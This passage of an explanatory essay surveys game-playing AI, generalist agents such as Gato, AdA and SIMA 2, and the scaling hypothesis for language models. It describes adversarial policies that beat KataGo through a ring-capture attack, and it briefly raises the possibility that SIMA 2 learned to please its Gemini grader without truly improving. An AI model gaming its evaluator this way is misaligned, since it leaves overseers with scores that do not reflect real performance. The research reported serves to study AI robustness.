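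Some critics challenged the idea that a single number can express every goal. In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), Vamplew and colleagues argued that an intelligent agent must balance several objectives and adapt when their importance changes, so it should track them separately. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Precup and Singh also co-wrote that paper.

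A more basic problem is that reward might be enough in principle while known methods need an impossible amount of experience. The 2021 paper doesn't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a small example of this problem. Its score defined the task well, but MuZero learned nothing useful from 20 billion frames of play.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed the claim that these programs had learned from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he pointed out that their designers had built in tree search, the rules, and convolution, a network design that detects the same local patterns anywhere on the board. He saw this as evidence that AI needs more built-in structure.

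His description was accurate, but later programs have done without much of the structure he listed. AlphaGo Zero used the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the value of a Go position, but AlphaZero did not. MuZero planned without the rules. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes a program that reached professional level at Go with a transformer instead of convolution. Tree search has persisted more than these other features, although MuZero, once trained, played Atari games well even with a single simulation per move. The remaining structure serves many games, so it doesn't add to the work people must do for each new one.

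### Losing to weak opponents

Strong results against ordinary opponents can hide large gaps in what a program has learned. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learns in the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. It had no access to the network's weights and could play only legal moves.

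The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked this method, a new adversary found a more serious weakness. A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the threat in time.

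This second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version, it still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts can also learn its strategy and use it without a computer's help. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, had won 14 of 15 games this way.

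Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs, training new adversaries against each.

| Repair | What happened |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack | A new ring attack won 56% of games at 65,536 visits per move |
| Nine rounds of training the attacker and the defender in turn | The final attacker won 42% at 65,536 visits, and a separately trained one won 81% at 512 |
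| A transformer in place of the convolutional network | Ring attacks still worked |

The first two repairs stopped the attacks KataGo had trained on and made new ones less effective when it searched deeply. But small changes to the shape or position of the ring defeated it again. Because changing the network design didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

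The comparison with people is a little unfair, since nobody can stop a Go professional from learning and then practise against them millions of times. A professional might have exploitable habits too. How people recover does seem telling, though. Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can learn the defence from a simple explanation, and that the variations that fooled the program make little difference to a human player. KataGo saw a great many examples and still did not learn the general idea.

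### Nim

The children's game Nim allows a stricter test, because mathematicians know the best move in every position. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, a player who always leaves an even number of ones in every column will win.

When Nim heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are written in binary, the eights and ones columns each contain an odd number of 1s, and the other two columns each contain an even number. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes the count even in every column, so it is a winning move.

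Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps (*Impartial Games*, 2022; published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026). With five heaps, the network distinguished winning from losing positions about 90% of the time. With six, its accuracy was just over 60%, and with seven it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The seven-heap starting position has three winning moves, but the program failed to settle on any of them after more than 4 million simulations.

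In one five-heap Nim position, the network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%. Four million simulations did not correct this, because the selection rule kept sending the search back to that move. The entire five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, so a plain exhaustive search of the kind used in the 1950s would have solved it easily.

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments to find the source of the difficulty. First, they replaced the network with lookup tables that stored each position separately, which roughly doubled the accuracy of move choices. Then they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The network learned that game within ten rounds of training. So the self-play loop was working, but the network had trouble learning odd and even. Part of a chess or Go board usually gives some indication of who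 is ahead, whereas hiding one small heap in Nim can leave no indication at all.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position. Self-play is designed to produce champions. Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say a traditional alpha–beta search would find it almost instantly.

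The experiment was small, however, with a modest network and at most 100 search simulations per move in training. Zhou and Riis say they did not set out to prove that the method cannot master Nim. Riis's later work, summarised on the page *NIM*, found that a network shown the previous position as well as the current one can learn a local rule for restoring the balance. This is good evidence against a permanent barrier, although a person who understood Nim worked out what the network needed to see.

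### The data-hunger objection

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, about 600 times as many as the roughly 73,000 a person would play at ten games a day for twenty years. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed even more practice. It first imitated a large collection of human games, then went through roughly 60,000 years of self-play, spread over a league of agents that trained together. A professional who has practised ten hours a day for fifteen years has a little over six years of playing time. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players.

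Critics infer that these systems lack whatever allows people to learn quickly. This weakness is hard to see in games, because a computer can generate as much practice as it needs. Most human work can't be practised this way. Nobody can negotiate 44 million treaties to find out what works, for example. A method that learns this slowly would therefore never become general, however much compute it had.

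The usual reply is that human learners don't start from zero. They have evolved eyes and brains suited to a world of objects, and they learn much more during childhood. A beginner at chess already understands turns, threats and opponents, and can read a book of openings that other people took centuries to work out. Dubey and colleagues tested part of this reply in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). When they redrew a simple video game so that ladders, keys and enemies were no longer recognizable, people took far longer to finish it.

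The reply explains part of the gap, though nobody knows how to convert evolution into a number of games. The extent to which the gap has narrowed without a change of paradigm is stronger evidence. MuZero's best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version that reused old experience needed 200 million frames, about 39 days, and still reached a median of 731% of the human score. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye and colleagues refined MuZero further and tested their program on 26 Atari games, not including *Montezuma's Revenge*. After two hours of play on each game, about as much practice as the human testers had, the program's median score was about 109% of the human level, though it beat the testers on only about half of the games.

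Those results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning with search inherently learns thousands of times more slowly than a person. They come from simple games with frequent rewards, though, and each network still had to learn its game from scratch. A person who takes up shogi after chess already knows to look for forks and protect the king. AlphaZero's networks had no such experience to draw on, so the huge amount of practice they needed doesn't show how quickly the same method would learn a new game after training on many others.

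## Gato, AdA and SIMA 2 as single agents trained on many games

MuZero used a separate network for each of 57 Atari games. The obvious next step was to train one network on many games and test whether this helped it with a new one. DeepMind did this with Gato in 2022, AdA in 2023 and SIMA 2 in 2025, using a different method each time.

### Gato: everything as tokens

Gato is a single transformer with about 1.2 billion weights. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained it on 604 tasks, including Atari games, navigation in 3D worlds and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It also captions images and holds simple conversations. Like a language model, it takes in a sequence of numbered tokens and predicts the next one. This works for a robot arm because the team found a way to write everything as tokens:

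- Text becomes word fragments numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes a series of patches, each 16 pixels square.
- A button press becomes a whole number between 0 and 1,023.
- A continuous quantity, such as the torque on a robot's joint, goes into one of 1,024 bins, numbered from 32,000 upwards.

A game is then a long sequence of observations and actions. Gato predicts the next action token, the surrounding software turns it back into a button press, and the game returns a new screen. For a sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_L$, training reduces the loss

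$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \log p(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The factor $m_l$ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for observations, so Gato, unlike MuZero, doesn't learn to predict what its actions lead to. If it gives the correct button a probability of 0.8, that token adds 0.22 to the loss. A probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

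Gato learned by imitating the actions of specialist reinforcement-learning agents. People therefore still had to obtain a specialist for each environment before Gato could learn anything about it.

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play is 0% and the expert is 100%. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size only on 51 Atari games, and it beat the average human on 44 of them. On the other seven, the experts it imitated were also below the human average. Training on so many different tasks seems to have made Gato less skilled, at least at this size.

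To measure the effect of size, *A Generalist Agent* compared versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights. Given the same amount of training data, the larger versions scored clearly higher. But the comparison covered only tasks the models had been trained on, where a bigger network is expected to do better.

### Where Gato's training failed to carry over

Reed and colleagues tested transfer by leaving four tasks out of the training data. They then fine-tuned the 364-million-weight version on each task, continuing its training on a limited number of demonstrations. For comparison, they also fine-tuned networks with narrower prior training or none.

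| Held-out task | Which earlier training helped |
|---|---|
| Swinging a simulated pole upright | All the data helped most, then data from similar tasks. Text and images alone gave no benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | The same order, but text and images alone made the result worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Other tasks in the same 3D world were enough. Text and images alone also helped |
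| The Atari game *Boxing* | None. A network starting from random weights seemed to do best |

The *Boxing* result is awkward for the idea that broad training leads to generality, because Gato's training included dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game's screen looked too different from the rest of the data. Even if they are right, knowledge that depends so heavily on the look of the screen is quite narrow.

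Transfer worked much better between tasks that resembled each other. All the robot data in Gato's original training showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. The team fine-tuned Gato on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took less than three hours in total, along with some simulated ones. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in 0.5%. In simulation, larger versions of Gato also needed fewer demonstrations to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes. This is the paper's best evidence that transfer improves with model size, though it concerns a close variant of a trained task.

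Ideally, Gato would have learned a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, with no further training. Early tests showed no significant benefit from these demonstrations. One likely reason is that Gato could process only 1,024 tokens at a time. The robot's two camera images use 128 tokens per time step, so fewer than eight steps fit, or under 0.4 seconds of a 20-second attempt.

### "The game is over"

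Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and one of Gato's senior authors, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The game is over!" The Gato paper more cautiously predicted that scaling the same approach would produce a useful general-purpose agent, but said that no agent could be expected to excel at tasks far outside its training.

In *Scaling False Peaks*, Henney (2022) called Gato a false summit, a lower peak that climbers mistake for the top. He argued that large systems usually need a different design from small ones. For example, a small business can run on spreadsheets, but Amazon doesn't run on bigger spreadsheets. The analogy shows that scaling can require a redesign, but not that neural networks have reached that point. His argument about learning efficiency is stronger. People can usually play a new game tolerably after hearing the rules and practising once or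 twice, but training on dozens of Atari games had not even made *Boxing* easier for Gato to learn.

Another critique, O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, asked how many tasks a system would have to master to count as general, and whether anyone could list them all. This is a serious problem if a system must train on every task separately, but a complete list is unnecessary if broad training makes new tasks easier to learn.

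According to the same article, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks some "fundamental concepts" are missing and nobody yet knows what they are. Gary Marcus, by contrast, has long argued that deep learning must be combined with symbolic reasoning, which manipulates explicit symbols according to rules. LeCun's view is hard to test because it doesn't name the missing concepts. It is easier to test De Freitas's view, which implies that larger networks with broader training should get better at tasks they weren't trained on.

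### AdA: learning within a few attempts

DeepMind's next system, AdA, was a cleaner test of that prediction. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained AdA by reinforcement learning, so it had no human or expert games to imitate. AdA practised in XLand, a program that generates 3D worlds containing simple coloured objects.

Each XLand task has a goal and a set of rules about what happens when objects meet. For instance, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. The program can hide some of the rules from the agent, which then has to discover them by experiment. More than 10^40 tasks are possible.

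AdA gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world resets after every attempt, but AdA keeps its memory, a transformer that takes in recent observations, actions and rewards. Training rewards AdA over the whole series of attempts, which favours networks that explore early and use what they find later. After training, the weights stay fixed, and AdA adapts to a new task only through its memory.

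In one test task, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried different pairs in its first attempts. Once it found the right one, it repeated that combination with less wasted movement.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn much from. AdA therefore trained on tasks chosen by an automatic curriculum, which estimated how far AdA fell short of the best possible result on each task and kept those with the largest shortfall. As AdA improved, the selected tasks became more complex. Agents trained this way did far better than agents trained on randomly selected tasks.

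AdA's score improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the generator. On 30 tasks designed by hand, its scores rose from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players' scores did.

This partly answers the objection that game-playing AI needs too much data, since a network that has already trained on a huge number of tasks can learn a similar one in minutes. But AdA's earlier training took 100 billion steps, which is about 420 years of play at 7.5 observations a second.

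### What scale did for AdA, and what it did not

AdA's results on unseen tasks improved with scale, as we would expect if the gap between game-playing AI and general intelligence is one of degree. Across transformers ranging from 6 million to 265 million weights, larger networks scored higher, especially when they had more attempts in which to adapt. Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised scores, and it helped the larger of two networks more.

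But when the team trained the 265-million-weight network from scratch, it did much worse than one with 23 million weights. It overtook the smaller network only when its training began with a period of imitating an already trained agent. The biggest network was also not always the best use of a given amount of compute.

The choice of architecture mattered even more. A recurrent network, an older design that compresses all its past inputs into a running summary, failed to adapt even when it was as large as the transformer. Adding attention, the mechanism that lets transformers retrieve information from particular earlier moments, made up most of the difference. The lack of a specific component had held the recurrent network back, as LeCun and Marcus suspect is true of today's systems, but that component already existed and fitted into an ordinary neural network.

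AdA's main limitation was XLand. The figure of 10^40 tasks exaggerates their variety, because it counts combinations of a limited set of objects, rules and goals. AdA failed a hand-designed task that people could do, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such tool use is extremely rare in XLand. AdA also watched human demonstrations before some tasks, which sometimes helped a great deal but could not make up for what the training tasks lacked. All these tests took place inside XLand, so they don't show whether AdA could have learned even a simple Atari game.

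### SIMA 2: adding a language model

Commercial video games vary far more than XLand tasks, since different studios design them with different graphics, menus and rules. In 2024 DeepMind introduced SIMA, an agent that follows short instructions in many 3D games. It sees only the screen and acts through the keyboard and mouse, so it needs no special interface for each game.

Its successor, SIMA 2, was announced in November 2025. The SIMA Team (2025) started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model that can also process images. They fine-tuned it on recordings of people playing games, paired with instructions such as "Craft a stone axe", and mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check. The training used seven commercial games and three research environments.

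In these ten environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced human players. The team also tested both agents on ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 types of task in Minecraft, having kept both games out of the gameplay training.

| | ASKA | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| First SIMA | Little beyond opening the map or picking up a nearby object | Completed 2 of 50 task types |
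| SIMA 2 | Success rate more than 10 percentage points higher | Success rate more than 10 points higher; completed 26 of 50 task types |
| People new to the game | About 32% success | About 19% success |

The 26 task types are those in which SIMA 2 had some success, so the figure doesn't mean that it succeeded in half its attempts. The human figures come from a smaller selection of tasks. The SIMA Team say SIMA 2 is "approaching" the level of a person playing these games for the first time, but warn against reading too much into the comparison. People often ran out of time, whereas SIMA 2 tended to explore badly.

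The comparison also leaves out how quickly people learn from playing, which is the ability that matters most here. After two or three tasks they no longer counted as beginners, so the team measured only their first attempts. SIMA 2 has a short memory and would not improve in the same way without further training.

Further training did help, and it needed no new human demonstrations. The team had one Gemini model propose tasks in ASKA and another score SIMA 2's attempts out of 100, then trained SIMA 2 on the results. At first SIMA 2 passed the threshold for success on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but eventually it passed on all of them, with a higher average score than experienced players. Since Gemini supplied both the training signal and the final scores, SIMA 2 may partly have learned to get higher scores from Gemini without doing the tasks better. But it also got further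 in the game itself and built a shelter within an hour, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

### How much the language model contributed

Combining Gemini's pretraining with gameplay training worked much better than using either alone. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. Gameplay training without a pretrained language model was also insufficient, judging by the first SIMA's results in Minecraft.

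Some of SIMA 2's behaviour clearly came from Gemini. It followed instructions in French and Chinese, although all the gameplay instructions it was trained on were in English. It also recognised a campfire in ASKA's unfamiliar graphics, which the first SIMA failed to do. Minecraft was not entirely new to it, because the internet has so much material about the game. ASKA is a fairer test in this respect, since it only became available in June 2024.

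The size of Gemini's contribution remains uncertain, because SIMA 2 differed from its predecessor in other ways too, including the added reinforcement learning. Specialising also left SIMA 2 with lower scores than the original Gemini model, by about 15% on a mathematics test and about 20% on a science test, in relative terms. The SIMA Team call this a minor regression, but the drops seem larger than that.

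*Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes a model with even broader training. The model could already handle images and text, and was then trained on more than 500 games, along with programming and other computer tasks. It roughly doubled the previous best success rate on Minecraft tasks, but Minecraft was in its training data. The paper describes the model's generality on 3D web games it had not seen as close to that of people new to those games.

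Game-TARS also shows that training on many games can produce habits instead of understanding. The model kept pressing keys that were common in its training data, such as W to walk forward, even when the instructions assigned the action to another key. Randomly changing the keys during training reduced this problem, because the model then had to read the instructions.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) addressed the shortage of gameplay data by automatically extracting players' actions from 40,000 hours of public video, covering more than 1,000 games, and training a model to imitate them. This makes adding another game much less work, provided people have already posted recordings of themselves playing it.

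Even so, the game researcher Julian Togelius argues that language models still almost always fail at games they have not seen, as Popular Science reports in *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

De Freitas was right that broader training and larger networks can improve performance on unseen tasks, but when the training consisted mainly of games and control tasks, the improvement was mostly limited to tasks similar to the trained ones. SIMA 2 generalized further by drawing on what Gemini had learned from text and images. This is more than scaling relative to the first SIMA, because it changes what the system learns from, but it looks more like scaling relative to Gato, whose training mix already included about 15% text and images. The gain on unseen games therefore doesn't settle whether the gap is one of degree or kind, but it suggests that earlier agents needed something besides more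 games.

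## GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

The strongest case that the gap is one of degree comes from language models such as Gemini, which DeepMind used to build SIMA 2. Few researchers took it seriously until 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights.

### Why predicting text rewards many skills

Like Gato, a language model learns to predict the next token, but it trains only on text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains each token the model has to predict.

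Chess training rewards only knowledge that helps win chess games. Many more kinds of knowledge help a model predict text, because people write about so many subjects. Completing "48 plus 76 is" takes arithmetic, and continuing a new short story takes some grasp of how its characters think.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen describes the order in which a model picks up such knowledge. He measures its average error in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

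| Error in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet |
| About 5 | How common each letter is |
| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | How to form sentences that make some sense |
| 1–2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Gwern's figure for human readers |

Later improvements look tiny on this scale. In a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream, always predicting "she" instead of guessing between "he" and "she" improves a model's score by less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes such as describing a dead character as alive add even less to the average because they are rare. Gwern concludes that the last fractions of a bit require the most intelligence.

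Gwern argues that a model can lower its error at first by memorizing, since a table of stored sums is easier to learn than addition. But no table can hold all the arithmetic on the internet, so with enough varied data, a general procedure for adding predicts better.

### The power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how prediction improves with scale. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then tested them on pages held back from training. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the results fitted a simple formula:

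$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

- $L$ is the average loss per test token, calculated as for Gato. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.
- $C$ is the compute used in training.
- $C_c$ is a constant fitted to the results.

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 3.0 nats, for example, would fall to 2.67. A loss of 3.0 is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.67 to a choice among about 14.5. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

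The returns therefore diminished steeply but regularly, following the same trend over about eight orders of magnitude of compute. The network's proportions hardly affected performance, but the type of network did. An older recurrent design matched a transformer at predicting tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other text they had not trained on. The loss was slightly higher than on the kind of text used in training, but the two fell in parallel as the models grew. Transfer therefore improved with scale, though only from one kind of writing to another.

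Some of what people write is unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero and the formula can't hold forever. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their trends would break down by around 10^12 weights, give or take a factor of ten.

### Balancing model size and data

Kaplan and colleagues found that bigger models reached the same loss with less text, so they advised spending most extra compute on model size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate.

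| With ten times the compute | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in weights | 5.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Increase in training text | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule against Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion weights. *EfficientLLM* (2025) reports that Gopher was trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly one per weight. Hoffmann's team used similar compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 points more than Gopher.

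A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), disputed the confidence intervals on one of the paper's three estimates, but the rule of equal growth has held up. That rule makes data a much tighter constraint. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight, and at Chinchilla's ratio it would have needed 3.5 trillion.

### What GPT-3 could do

Earlier language models usually needed thousands of labelled examples and further training for each new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a big enough model could manage with an instruction and a few examples in its prompt. In this approach, called in-context learning, the model's weights stay fixed, so anything it learns from the examples lasts only while they remain in the prompt.

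| Percentage correct | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing random symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word with all but its first and last letters scrambled | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

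GPT-3 outperformed systems trained specially for the trivia questions. When given many examples, it also scored higher on the analogies than college applicants, who averaged 57%. The symbol-removal task is better evidence of learning, because web pages are unlikely to contain it and GPT-3 could rarely do it without examples.

GPT-3 did poorly at judging whether one sentence implies another and on some reading-comprehension tests. But people had to supply far less for each new task. Bigger models also made better use of the examples in their prompts, so scale seemed to improve the ability to pick up a task as well as the store of knowledge. Gato, two years later, got no significant benefit from demonstrations in its prompt.

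This breadth came mainly from the variety of GPT-3's training data. Gwern puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second), only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Doubling AlphaGo Zero's training would have produced only a somewhat better Go player, which is why the scaling hypothesis specifies varied data.

GPT-3 did not change minds immediately. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalls that the consensus at first was that the GPT-3 paper was "disappointing", because the much larger model had made only moderate gains on standard tests. Within about six months, people had used the model themselves, the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were calling the result obvious. Gwern had been sceptical of scaling for years and had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion weights.

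### The argument for a difference of degree

The argument has four premises:

1. Methods that exploit growing compute eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
2. In text prediction, loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows.
3. As the loss falls, models gain skills that nobody designed.
4. Predicting varied text well enough would take the full range of abilities that people use when they write.

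Gwern's conclusion, the strong scaling hypothesis, is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, intelligence is "just" simple learning applied to varied experience at a large enough scale.

The first premise comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit computation, mainly search and learning, had proved the most effective over 70 years of AI research. Building in human knowledge helps in the short term, but general methods overtake it as computation gets cheaper. He therefore wanted researchers to build in only methods for discovering knowledge.

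Go fits this lesson well, since AlphaGo Zero did not train on human games and was stronger than the versions that did. But the lesson is about which method works best on a given task. Deep Blue's search also exploited computation, and more computation would have improved only its chess. The argument therefore needs the other premises to get from success at a given task to general intelligence.

GPT-3 strengthened the second premise by extending the power law over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only a slight deviation. Its arithmetic also provided evidence for the third. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 addition problems from their test and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating more than recalling.

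Gwern also describes a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind in 2020. On this view, researchers still have to invent several components, roughly as the brain has several parts, but they can then scale each one. If that is right, scaling is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient.

### From lower loss to general competence

The fourth premise is the weakest, because it concerns near-perfect prediction, which actual models only approach. Gwern asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts the next character of every text as well as a person can. But a model can match people's average loss without matching them on every text, because it can make up for bad reasoning by predicting names, dates and stock phrases better than people do.

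In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises a similar problem through a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The sceptic points out that language models already predict the next token better than people do. If so, a model can have a lower average loss than people without having all their abilities. This is partly because of the training objective. Brown and colleagues note that it weights every token equally, although some matter much more than others. An error in a proof's crucial step may add no more to the loss than an unexpected adjective.

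Gwern admits that his theoretical argument feels like "a magic trick". A model might need more text than exists, or spend its whole capacity on surface details, but he was persuaded because GPT-3 worked.

Gwern's account of GPT-3 seems to contain a slip, however. He says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. In the same unit, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter. The correction makes the gain in abilities more striking, because a smaller fall in loss accompanied it. It also shows how hard it is to predict from the loss which abilities a model will gain. Gwern wrote that he could not say what a further drop of about 30% would bring and that, as far as he knew, nobody else could either.

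### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some skills seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 got two-digit sums right only about half the time and solved almost every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The full model scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

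Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often creates the apparent jump in ability. Suppose an answer has four digits and earns credit only if all four are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right about 6% of the time. With 70% accuracy per digit the score is 24%, with 90% it is 66%, and with 98% it is 92%. Steady improvement on single digits therefore looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough. When the researchers gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

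A wide gap between model sizes can also make an improvement look more sudden than it is. OpenAI tested no model between 13 billion and 175 billion weights, so its results can't show how abruptly arithmetic improved within that range.

Scoring may not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even when performance was scored on a continuous scale. That would fit Gwern's suggestion that a general procedure suddenly displaces memorized answers.

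The dispute matters to the question of degree or kind mainly when progress seems to stall. If a test gives credit only for perfect answers, scores can stay flat while a model steadily improves, and researchers may conclude too early that the model is missing a component.

### Running out of text

Patel's sceptic estimated in 2023 that a model able to write a scientific paper reliably would need 100,000 times more data than was available. He argued that better algorithms and reusing the same text would help, but not nearly enough.

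Even if the estimate were right, it wouldn't show a difference of kind. A gap that a larger internet would close is one of degree, though people might never be able to close it. The shortage is evidence of a deeper problem only if models need so much text because they generalize badly. Patel's sceptic thinks they do, because a child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, whereas a model has to be trained on such an idea many times in different contexts. In-context learning is much faster, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

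Believers in scaling reply that models can produce their own training data. A model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts can train on the success, then succeed more often and move on to harder problems. Genewein and colleagues expect that training on data from a model's own interactions, in simulations and the real world, may overcome the shortage of data fairly smoothly. This may well work, but the model would then be learning from its own attempts and interactions as well as from predicting text, so it does little to support the claim that scaling text prediction is enough.

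### Broader coverage or generality

Kriuk bases his verdict of "broader narrow intelligence" on three tests: coverage of many tasks, independent adaptation to new ones, and changes of structure. He calls scale "triumphant" on coverage, but gives it only partial credit for adaptation and almost none for structure.

On adaptation, he argues that people have been "moved, not removed", since they still choose a model's prompts, settings and reference documents. He adds that a leading model in 2026 takes far more people to build and run than a narrow system did in 2016.

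That comparison is based on the number of people per system, but generality depends on how much work each additional task requires. Deep Blue's team spent years on one game. A language model may have more builders, but their work serves thousands of tasks, and a user can often add another by typing a sentence. Employees also need a manager to explain the job, and we don't consider them narrow for that reason.

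Kriuk's stronger point is that the internet contains examples of so many tasks that a model may seem general when it is mostly recognizing things it has seen. Brown and colleagues raised the same doubt about GPT-3. They suggested that its performance could reflect anything from recognizing a familiar task in a new format to learning a skill from scratch, and that this probably differed between tasks. Training on more text makes a model more useful, but it also makes it harder to find tasks that are truly unfamiliar to the model.

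### What benchmarks leave out

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) accepts the scaling laws but denies that high scores show progress towards general intelligence. Drawing on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, he lists 23 requirements and argues that existing benchmarks don't cover them all. One requirement is symbol grounding, the connection between a system's words and the things they refer to.

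He cites studies of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want. In one, GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most of a set of standard tests. In another, language models did much worse when researchers reworded the problems to make them less familiar. A good score on the standard tests was therefore poor evidence of a robust ability.

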